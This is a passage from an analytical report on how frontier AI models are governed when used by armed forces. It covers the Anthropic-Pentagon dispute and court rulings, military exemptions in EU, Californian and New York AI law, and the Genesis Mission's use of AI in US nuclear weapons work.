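These are good reasons to switch suppliers, but weaker reasons to punish Anthropic, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract without telling other agencies and contractors to drop the company too. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

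### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument about autonomous warfare mainly concerns reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet do this work dependably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company based its proposed limits on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. A manufacturer that knows its product fails in some conditions has a reason to tell its customers, and most of them would want to know.

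Anthropic has a different reason for its limit on surveillance. It believes that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei rejected the phrase "all lawful uses" because US law permits domestic surveillance. The surveillance limit therefore rests on a judgement about what the law ought to be, so the Pentagon's point about elected government applies more strongly to it than to the limit on weapons.

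Even the argument about reliability has gaps. It should weaken as models improve, but Anthropic's safety framework sets no level of performance at which the company would lift the limit. Anthropic also had not published any test of Claude as an autonomous weapon when it made the argument. Its September tests, half a year later, instead measured the quality of the guidance software that Claude writes. The company may have had good private evidence, but outsiders have to trust its description.

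The limit was also narrower than it sounds, because Claude could still find and rank targets for an officer to approve, possibly within seconds. Most questions about how well a model chooses targets therefore applied to work that Anthropic was willing to do.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon based the designation on two laws. One is section 3252, a procurement statute that grew out of Congress's worries in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed that part of its case there and the rest in a district court in California.

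On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She called the government's case "slim". It rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the bans. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
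|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage the system or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage the product or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it was owed one before the penalty | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond |
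| Result | Designation and bans unlawful | Designation lawful |

The first three rows explain how both rulings can stand. An American company that openly refuses a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system. It fits more easily under a law about "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, depending on what "manipulate" means. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, explains that the majority read the word neutrally, to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something. On this reading, the company's motive is irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors", and warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon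 found unreasonable.

The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling removes the broader penalties, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic.

In their constitutional rulings, the two courts reached opposite conclusions about why the government acted. Lin relied on the officials' words, including a memo in which Michael counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Lin also noted that on 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The appeals court held that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's views on regulating AI.

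The courts also gave different weight to the same incidents. According to the D.C. Circuit, Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, including in a 2025 incident involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had raised a question with a contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

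On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

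The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. According to Constantin, Michael said in September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth's January order left other suppliers little room to bargain. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work shortly before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Toh and Mullins conclude that the Pentagon's newer agreements, including a classified one with Google that the press reported in April, appear to give the department more control over how it uses the models.

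OpenAI said its deal contained much the same limits as Anthropic had wanted, but the wording it published was looser. It allowed use for all lawful purposes, and barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can therefore partly move this limit by changing its own policy, whereas under Anthropic's terms it would have needed the company's agreement.

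OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It said it could check for itself whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits, because it would run the model only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and involve employees with security clearances. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the promised "safety layer" "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal, and no public evidence shows whether the controls work. If they do, OpenAI can learn more about military use of its models than Anthropic could.

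### Does military business discourage testing?

Safety testing depends on developers looking for faults in products they want to sell. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised Anthropic's nuclear classifier, and West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that military sales make this conflict of interest worse. The paper begins with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that experts can estimate how often a reactor will fail and how many people will die, but that the public and its representatives should decide how many deaths are acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life.

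Nobody has set a comparable limit for AI in military systems. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have set their own, although they profit when armed forces adopt their products. The companies justify quick adoption by pointing to an arms race with China. They also borrow terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and give them weaker meanings, so a product can appear to have passed the kind of examination a reactor or aircraft would face. Khlaaf and West expect the opposite of what the companies promise, because armed forces that adopt unreliable systems give their enemies more weaknesses to exploit.

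The dispute supports part of this argument. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns, and the Pentagon then moved its work to those vendors. A developer that saw this has a commercial reason not to look for faults that it would have to mention. Losing the contract was only a small part of the pressure. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

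Anthropic does not fit the argument from self-interest well. It had the same interest in selling as its rivals, but it still said that its product wasn't good enough for one of the jobs its customer might want done, so self-interest doesn't determine what every developer will do. But if companies that raise doubts are replaced by companies that don't, standards could fall even when most developers mean well.

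Starr's distinction also partly supports the Pentagon. If engineers should measure risk and leave the decision to the public's representatives, Anthropic exceeded its role by insisting on a limit. But Khlaaf and West want legislatures and regulators to take part in such decisions, and Hegseth's order came from the executive alone. In their view, the country needs a public standard that neither Anthropic nor Hegseth can write.

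### The case that contracts improve testing

A defence contract can also give a developer stronger reasons to test its systems and better means of doing so. Some of the most important information is secret, and a company can't get it without cleared staff or a government partner, as Anthropic's nuclear work showed. Military officers can tell a developer which failures would matter in a real headquarters. The developer also has a strong incentive to test because it would be publicly embarrassed if its system killed the wrong people.

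Amodei's January email is the most serious statement of this view in the court record. In it, he treats the company's knowledge of how Claude fails as something useful it can offer the Pentagon. A limit based on reliability also requires the developer to know where the model fails before it can say where the limit belongs. An agreement to "all lawful uses" creates no such need, because the developer can leave the customer to judge whether the model is suitable.

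A contract may bring a developer little access, as Anthropic found. The company had a clearance, a contract and a special model for the government, yet it could not see a single prompt. Its investigators found weapons projects among ordinary customers by looking at what people were doing with Claude, but they could not do this on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic relied mainly on what officials chose to tell it.

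According to the district court, the Pentagon and cloud companies evaluate each new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise these tests. An advantage of this separation is that it keeps the developer's conflict of interest out of the final check. But the Pentagon has its own reasons to want a good result, since Hegseth has told it to adopt AI quickly. It also does not publish the scores.

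Khlaaf and West would also object to the comparison with people. They argue that AI systems fail in ways unlike human failures and hard to predict, so a model that matches the average analyst could still make mistakes no analyst would make. For example, a model might identify vehicles as accurately as a trained officer overall and still mistake every ambulance of one unusual type for a troop carrier, without this showing in its average score.

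The court arguments about unpredictability show that people can use the same test result for different purposes. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both later ruled for the Pentagon. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Unpredictability is a good reason for caution about any frontier model, but not for excluding Anthropic while keeping its rivals. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

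### Effects on assessment so far

The clearest documented effect is that some government work with Anthropic stopped. After Trump's order, the nuclear agency NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The court record does not show whether these covered the nuclear classifier. Lin suspended Trump's order on 26 March. Other cooperation continued or grew. In April Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model, and several agencies began using it or preparing to. So the government could still examine Anthropic's strongest models for danger while calling the company a risk.

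It is much harder to show that contracts caused developers to leave conventional weapons out of their safety frameworks. Anthropic's May 2025 framework already limited its weapons thresholds to CBRN, two months before the company won its large Pentagon contract. Anthropic was selling to defence agencies by then, so a commercial motive is still possible, but the reasons developers give, such as severity and the difficulty of measurement, would explain the omission without one. Comparing companies doesn't help much either. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have the same omission and were not among the four contract winners of 2025, but they supply the US military in other ways.

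Anthropic's tests of targeting and drone software are also ambiguous evidence of how defence contracts affect assessment. The company published them while it was losing its Pentagon work, which might suggest that developers are freer to study weapons when they have less military business to protect. But Anthropic says it ran the tests because investigators had found customers building weapons with Claude, which is a sufficient reason. OpenAI, Google and xAI all work for the Pentagon and have not published similar tests, but this is just as hard to interpret, because a customer with classified needs might prefer to keep tests secret.

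The most important effect could be on what researchers are willing to say, though the evidence so far is mostly prediction. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the risks of AI among the people who understand it best. Lin accepted that the penalties would deter an ordinary speaker, which the government did not contest. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic says the appeals ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

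The appeals court upheld the exclusion because Anthropic had refused a contract term. It did not say that the Pentagon may punish a company for publishing bad test results. If the ruling stands, a developer that finds its model unfit for some military task can probably still publish the finding. Writing the finding into its contract as a limit on use would be much riskier, even though it would do more to prevent the model's use for that task.

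## Military exemptions in AI law

Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude were contract terms, because no American statute set them. Constantin argues that a European developer in the same dispute would also have only its contract to rely on, since the European Union's AI Act does not cover military uses and no regulator could step in. This is right about how an army uses a model, but the Act also requires developers to assess the most powerful models they sell in Europe, and that duty still applies if they also sell to an army.

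Most AI laws leave conventional weapons out of compulsory assessment more because their lists of risks omit these weapons than because of their military exemptions.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" under Article 2(3). According to *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the exemption applies "where and in so far" as the purpose is military, regardless of who carries out the activity. It can therefore cover a private arms company as well as an army.

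The words "exclusively" and "in so far" keep the exemption narrow. Recital 24, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces, explains how it applies to dual-use systems. A recital guides the courts but is not binding by itself. In this one, the EU's lawmakers dealt with three situations:

- If someone uses a military system for a civilian or police purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies. Whoever puts the system to the new use must make sure that it complies.
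- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the company must comply with the Act. Armed forces can still use the system for military purposes outside the Act.
- If an army takes a civilian system and uses it for a military purpose, the Act does not cover that use.

For example, a company that sells drone-detection software only to armies is exempt. Once it offers the same software to airports, it has to comply, although nothing changes for the armies.

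What counts as "military" was disputed from the start. ECNL (2022), a European civil society organisation, objected that the draft law did not make clear whether military purposes included peacekeeping, stabilising a country after a conflict or helping other countries fight terrorism. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled the final wording late in their talks, and national security (exempt) is hard to separate in practice from public security (covered). For example, an intelligence agency and a police force might use the same software to look for the same bomber.

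In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to simplify it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but left the military exemption as it was.

### A model sold to both civilians and armies

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI "systems" and does not mention models. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes part of a system only when someone builds a product around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks targets. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act applies separately to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market.

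A developer that sells the same model to businesses and a defence ministry has legal duties for that model, even though the ministry's targeting program is exempt. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The law is less clear when a developer makes a version of a model only for the armed forces, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Read literally, Article 2(3) does not exempt that version, because the exemption covers AI systems and the version is a model. But the reasons in Recital 24 apply to it equally well, and a government would probably argue that the EU has no authority over its defence suppliers.

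The EU's detailed guidance, however, tells developers to take account of all versions of a model that together create a systemic risk, including versions with few or no safeguards. A military version that no longer refuses to discuss attacks could be one of these. In practice, the developer will most likely assess the underlying model that civilian customers also use and leave the military version to the ministry.

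### Whether the EU's Code of Practice could reach conventional weapons

That guidance is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

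Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Conventional weapons are not on this list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, then examine the nature and sources of each and decide which are systemic.

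Help with an armed drone clearly belongs on the initial list, as a risk to public security. The Code's examples of sources of risk also seem to cover it, since they include CBRN capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities", as well as the ability to control physical systems. However, it is unclear whether "such" means weapons in general or only weapons as destructive as CBRN.

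To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The market condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the impact can come from foreseeable harm to public safety or security. Drone software can probably also spread at scale, since it costs nothing to copy.

The main difficulty is the first characteristic, whether a capability is specific to the most advanced models, and this depends on the task. In Anthropic's September tests, software written by Opus 5 hit a parked car far more often than software written by the open-weight Kimi K3, so this ability was fairly specific to the most advanced models. Dropping weights on a still target was not, because Kimi K3 usually succeeded at that too. Giving instructions for an ordinary firearm would not meet this criterion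 at all.

A signatory must also consider what it learns from monitoring its model after release, along with information about similar models. Anthropic would therefore have to consider the Russian drone team and the other weapons projects it found on its platform. Other signatories with comparable models should arguably consider them too, since Anthropic published the cases.

If a developer identified drone guidance as a systemic risk, it would have to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and decide before release whether that risk was acceptable. It would then have to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The tests would have to get as much out of the model as real attackers could, so asking it a few questions without tools would not be enough.

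The Code could cover conventional weapons, but the developer first decides whether to include them. The AI Office can send the developer information that the developer must consider, and could question its reasons for leaving a risk out. No developer is publicly known to have added conventional weapons to the risks it assesses under the Code.

### How California and New York define catastrophe

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law of this kind. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, assess their models for "catastrophic risk" and summarise the results when they release a model.

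AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon
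- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

A model's help with an attack counts only if it fits one of the three descriptions, however many people die. Help with a truck bomb as deadly as the one in Oklahoma City would not count, because explosives are not CBRN weapons and the bomber would be human.

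The second one could cover some autonomous weapons. A frontier model that flew an armed drone and chose whom to kill, with nobody supervising, might be doing something that would be murder if a human did it. But a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that only wrote the drone's software would not have carried out the attack.

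SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists this among the exemptions that lawmakers added by amendment, along with one for already publicly accessible information. The federal exemption does not cover foreign governments or California's police.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definition and the same federal exception. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It goes a little further in exempting governments, because the amendments define a developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). An agency that trained its own frontier model would therefore have no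 duties under the act.

The two states also differ in how easily their lists could grow. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, a new state office will report every year from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of the law. It could suggest adding explosives or drones, though the legislature would have to agree.

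### Other treaties, frameworks and bills

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Countries that join it commit to assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not define catastrophic risk or name any weapons. It excludes national defence entirely, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. This exemption is broader than the EU's, which applies only if a system's purpose is exclusively military.

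China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, is the only one of these texts to name a weapon outside CBRN. It warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework is guidance, so it does not by itself require Chinese developers to test whether their models help with missiles. The wording may come from arms control, where governments often treat missiles alongside CBRN weapons because missiles can deliver them. If so, the warning would cover the long-range missile that the Yemen cell wanted, but perhaps not a small attack drone.

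| Text | How bad the harm must be | Weapons named | Exception for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Significant impact that can spread at scale, with no casualty figure | CBRN, with "other such weapon" capabilities as a possible source of risk | Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | CBRN | Lawful activity of the federal government |
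| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | CBRN | Same as California, and government bodies are not "developers" |
| Council of Europe convention | Not defined | None | National defence excluded, and national security optional |
| China, Framework 2.0 | No casualty figure | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile | None known |

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which can remain before Congress until January 2027. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and collect data on "adverse AI incidents", the term it uses where California uses "catastrophic risk". One of its examples is weaponisation by adversaries, which is broad enough to include drones and missiles. The bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 would instead require large AI contractors to report to the Pentagon. It would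 regulate companies because of military use, which the European and state laws treat as a reason for exemption.

### One drone program under two laws

Suppose an armed group uses a commercial frontier model to write guidance software for an attack drone. A year later, a European defence ministry signs a contract with the model's developer and has its engineers write similar software. The developer is a large American company that sells the model in Europe and California.

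In both cases, EU law required the developer to assess the model before release because it placed the model on the European market. The developer had to examine the four named risks, but it had to examine drone guidance only if its own search had identified that as a systemic risk. A developer that searched in good faith could have concluded that it was not one.

If the group kills someone with the drone, the developer would probably have to report a serious incident, because the Act's definition of such incidents includes deaths that an AI system indirectly leads to. The developer would also have to consider the attack in its next assessment. The ministry's drone system, by contrast, is exempt, so the Act requires neither the ministry nor the developer to assess whether that drone hits the right target. If the ministry later lends the system to border police, whoever uses it for policing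 must ensure it complies with the Act.

California's law requires the developer to assess the model for catastrophic risks, but neither use of the drone software counts as one. The developer doesn't have to test for either use, mention it in its published summary or report an attack to the state, even if the group kills 60 people. The federal exception doesn't apply in either case, because the group is not a government and the ministry belongs to a foreign one. The exception would apply if the Pentagon were the customer, but it would make no practical difference, because help with drone software isn't on the law's list of catastrophic risks.

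| Who uses the model | EU: must the developer assess drone guidance? | California: must it? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed group | Only if its own search identifies the risk | No |
| European defence ministry, ordinary version | Same duty for the model, none for the ministry's drone | No |
| European defence ministry, special military version | Probably not, but untested | No |
| Armed group, with a chemical weapon on the drone | Yes, as part of chemical attacks | Probably, as help to "release" a chemical weapon |

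The last row shows how much coverage depends on the list. The same guidance code would fall under both laws if the payload were chemical.

California's federal exception matters more in other cases. Without it, the definition would cover a lawful cyberattack in which a federal agency used a frontier model without meaningful human oversight and caused over $1 billion in damage.

### Why rules on autonomous weapons don't cover the model

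Governments have separate rules for autonomous weapons. The most detailed American ones are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that the weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The armed forces must test such weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review certain kinds before development and again before use.

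All of this applies to the complete weapon, including its sensors, software and explosive, because testing a model alone could not show whether a drone, for example, would hit the right target. The result depends as well on the drone's camera, the weather and the orders it has received. The law of war also places responsibility on the people who plan and order attacks, who choose weapons rather than the models inside them.

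But a frontier model can contribute to a weapon without being built into it. In the worked example, the model writes code, and the drone then flies without the model. The Pentagon would test the finished drone, but nobody would be required to assess how much the same model could help an armed group. A decision-support system also falls outside the senior review, because it doesn't attack anything itself.

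The directive is also an internal policy, so it does not bind developers directly. It applies to suppliers through the terms of procurement contracts and programmes, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a page by Modulos, which sells compliance software. The Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress.

Talks at the United Nations have taken the same approach. A group of government experts has worked for years on possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to finish its mandate. The group's draft text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can select and attack a target without human intervention. A treaty based on this definition would restrict what states build and use. A general-purpose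 model on a company's servers does not meet the definition, even if it could write all of the weapon's software.

The talks could still affect developers indirectly. If states agreed that certain weapons were illegal, developers would have a clearer reason to refuse to help build them, and governments could write the ban into their contracts. But the group works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Even if states reached one, armed groups would ignore it.

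### For and against the exemptions

The legal case for exempting armed forces rests on sovereignty. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU had limited power to regulate it. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act also calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. That law already governs whom an army may attack and how it must protect civilians, and rules written for products such as recruitment software could conflict with it.

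This argument is persuasive about how armies fight, but much less so about what developers should know before they sell a model. The law of war does not require a company to find out whether its model can guide a drone. Neither do criminal law and export controls, although they can punish people who build or sell weapons illegally. An exemption for what armies do is therefore no reason for developers to leave misuse by armed groups out of their tests.

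Secrecy is another argument for military exemptions, because a public report on how a military model fails would help an enemy deceive it. But lawmakers can protect secrets without giving up assessment. California and New York both let developers remove information from their published documents for national security reasons, provided they describe the kind of information they removed, give their reasons as far as possible, and keep the full version for five years. Signatories of the EU's Code give the AI Office their complete safety frameworks in confidence. The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit publication and to choose assessors with clearances, but not to forgo assessment.

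Critics of the European exemption worry most about technology that moves between military and civilian use. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University, who warns that the exemption leaves military AI "largely outside regulation" while the line between civilian and military AI is increasingly blurred. Lingevičius adds that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. This is slightly overstated, since Recital 24 does address them, but the critics are right that the binding articles contain very little about them.

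The practical side of this criticism is harder to answer. A company that develops a surveillance system for an army does not have to document the training data or test the system to the Act's standards. If a police force adopts the system five years later, the Act applies, but the records may not exist and the engineers may have left the company. The police would then have to prove that a product they didn't design is safe, using whatever information the company can still supply.

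A court might also narrow the exemption to match earlier European case law, as Verfassungsblog suggests. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that privacy law still applied when a government ordered phone companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies. Judges could similarly hold that a private AI developer keeps some duties even when its customer is an intelligence agency. The AI Act's wording makes such a ruling harder, because its exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity.

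Abolishing every military exemption would not make a test of drone guidance compulsory in the example of the armed group. To require one, California would have to add conventional weapons to its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU could require one without new legislation if the AI Office persuaded developers that their search for further risks should have identified this one.

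## AI that speeds up state weapons research

The weapons projects in Anthropic's misuse cases all broke the company's rules. But the US nuclear weapons laboratories use frontier models on government computers with the developer's agreement, and US law allows this.

Tests of how much a model helps novices are a poor guide to how much it would help expert scientists at state weapons laboratories, and no developer intends its classifiers to stop those scientists. The worry is that AI could speed up their work. If one nuclear power began to develop weapons much faster than the others, its rivals might fear that they could no longer deter it. They might then build up their own forces, or even attack before the gap grew.

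### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The department has 17 national laboratories, three of which (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design nuclear weapons. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, puts the mission's cost at $5 billion.

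Much of the mission is civilian. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26 problems, including fusion power, the electricity grid and water supply. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven that focus on nuclear weapons and national security. An eighth, on materials for "strategic deterrence", clearly belongs with them. Three of the eight are protective: responding to nuclear emergencies, detecting the spread of nuclear materials, and tracing where such materials came from. The other five concern the arsenal itself:

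- **Materials:** AI would help discover, test and approve materials for weapons. In one case the department hopes to shorten months of development to days.
- **Old records:** AI would turn eight decades of weapons tests and experiments, many still on paper, into data that scientists can search and simulate.
- **Experiments:** AI would plan and steer experiments so that the laboratories need fewer costly physical tests.
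- **Design and production:** AI would connect the sites that design weapons with those that make them, to deliver new weapons "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost".
- **Safety paperwork:** AI would cut planning and documentation time by more than half.

These are goals rather than results. NNSA, which runs the weapons work, described its aim more bluntly when it asked companies for ideas, saying its part of the mission included "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines". FedScoop (2026) reports that NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, described his job as running "the dark side" of Genesis.

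The civilian projects may also help the weapons programme. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons work at Livermore, points out that the laboratory leads ten Genesis projects and takes part in 19 more. The group says that even basic science there may strengthen the staff, facilities and computers used for weapons. It probably does, but so did the laboratory's physics long before AI, so this is weak evidence that the civilian projects have a hidden purpose.

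### Which models the laboratories use

OpenAI's agreement is the best documented. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer it planned to move to a classified network. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a press report that describes an OpenAI representative arriving with armed guards and the model's parameters in locked metal briefcases. The model was running by August, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified it as o3.

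Scientists from all three weapons laboratories share Venado. NNSA (2025) listed its uses as studying how plutonium ages, developing safeguards against biological threats, and other national security research, but did not mention warhead design. Williams (2026) wrote in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the Genesis platform will be used to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production.

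Williams also says that the laboratories licensed a commercial frontier model with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". The differences between these guardrails and the ordinary ones are not public. The computers are not connected to outside networks, so OpenAI presumably can't see what the scientists ask, just as Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude.

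Anthropic has a multi-year partnership with the Department of Energy that covers energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity, not weapons. Livermore had already begun using Claude, but NNSA paused its work with Anthropic's models in 2026, and it is unclear how much the laboratories use Claude now. Nvidia also takes part in Genesis, under a memorandum of understanding that, according to ExecutiveGov, covers areas such as nuclear energy, robotics and materials.

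Commercial models are only part of the Department of Energy's plan. Its *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes frontier reasoning models tuned for the department and for NNSA, and agents built on American companies' models. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the three weapons laboratories already have one such system, in which language-model agents help design targets for laser fusion experiments. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the US think tank IFP, concludes that off-the-shelf language models won't be enough and that the department will need specially built ones. A developer that tested only its own model before release would therefore miss much of what the laboratories could do with it.

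### A test vehicle built seven times faster

The main published result is Aires Tide, a vehicle without a warhead that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. In May 2026 the laboratories dropped two from 32,000 feet over Utah. NNSA (2026) calls the vehicle "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing".

In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, the project's lead at Sandia, says engineers connected the AI to their simulation software and gave it a problem, such as how to hold the payload in place without letting it overheat. The AI ran simulations, compared the results and offered several designs. The team went from "code to cone" in five months. If NNSA's figure covers that whole period, the traditional method would have taken almost three years.

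It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from AI, because the team also had two of the government's most powerful supercomputers and a 3D printer that produced the whole structure in four or five days. Nobody built the same vehicle with the printer but without the AI. Turner says the laboratories have data from similar projects to compare with, but NNSA has not published the comparison.

Weapons programmes can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. Williams (2026) said in a speech that NNSA had completed the first B61-13 nuclear bomb almost a year early and a major part of the W80-4 warhead 18 months early. Williams credited the bomb's early completion to managers who told their staff to accept more risk. If the laboratories had used AI heavily during that programme, someone could easily have credited AI instead.

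### How a tenfold gain becomes a twofold one

Faster design shortens a weapons programme only as far as the other stages allow. Suppose AI makes 60% of a programme ten times faster and leaves the remaining 40%, testing and production, unchanged. The first part now takes 6% of the original time, so the whole programme takes 46% of it and runs about 2.2 times faster. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

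overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. In the example, the overall speedup is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2.

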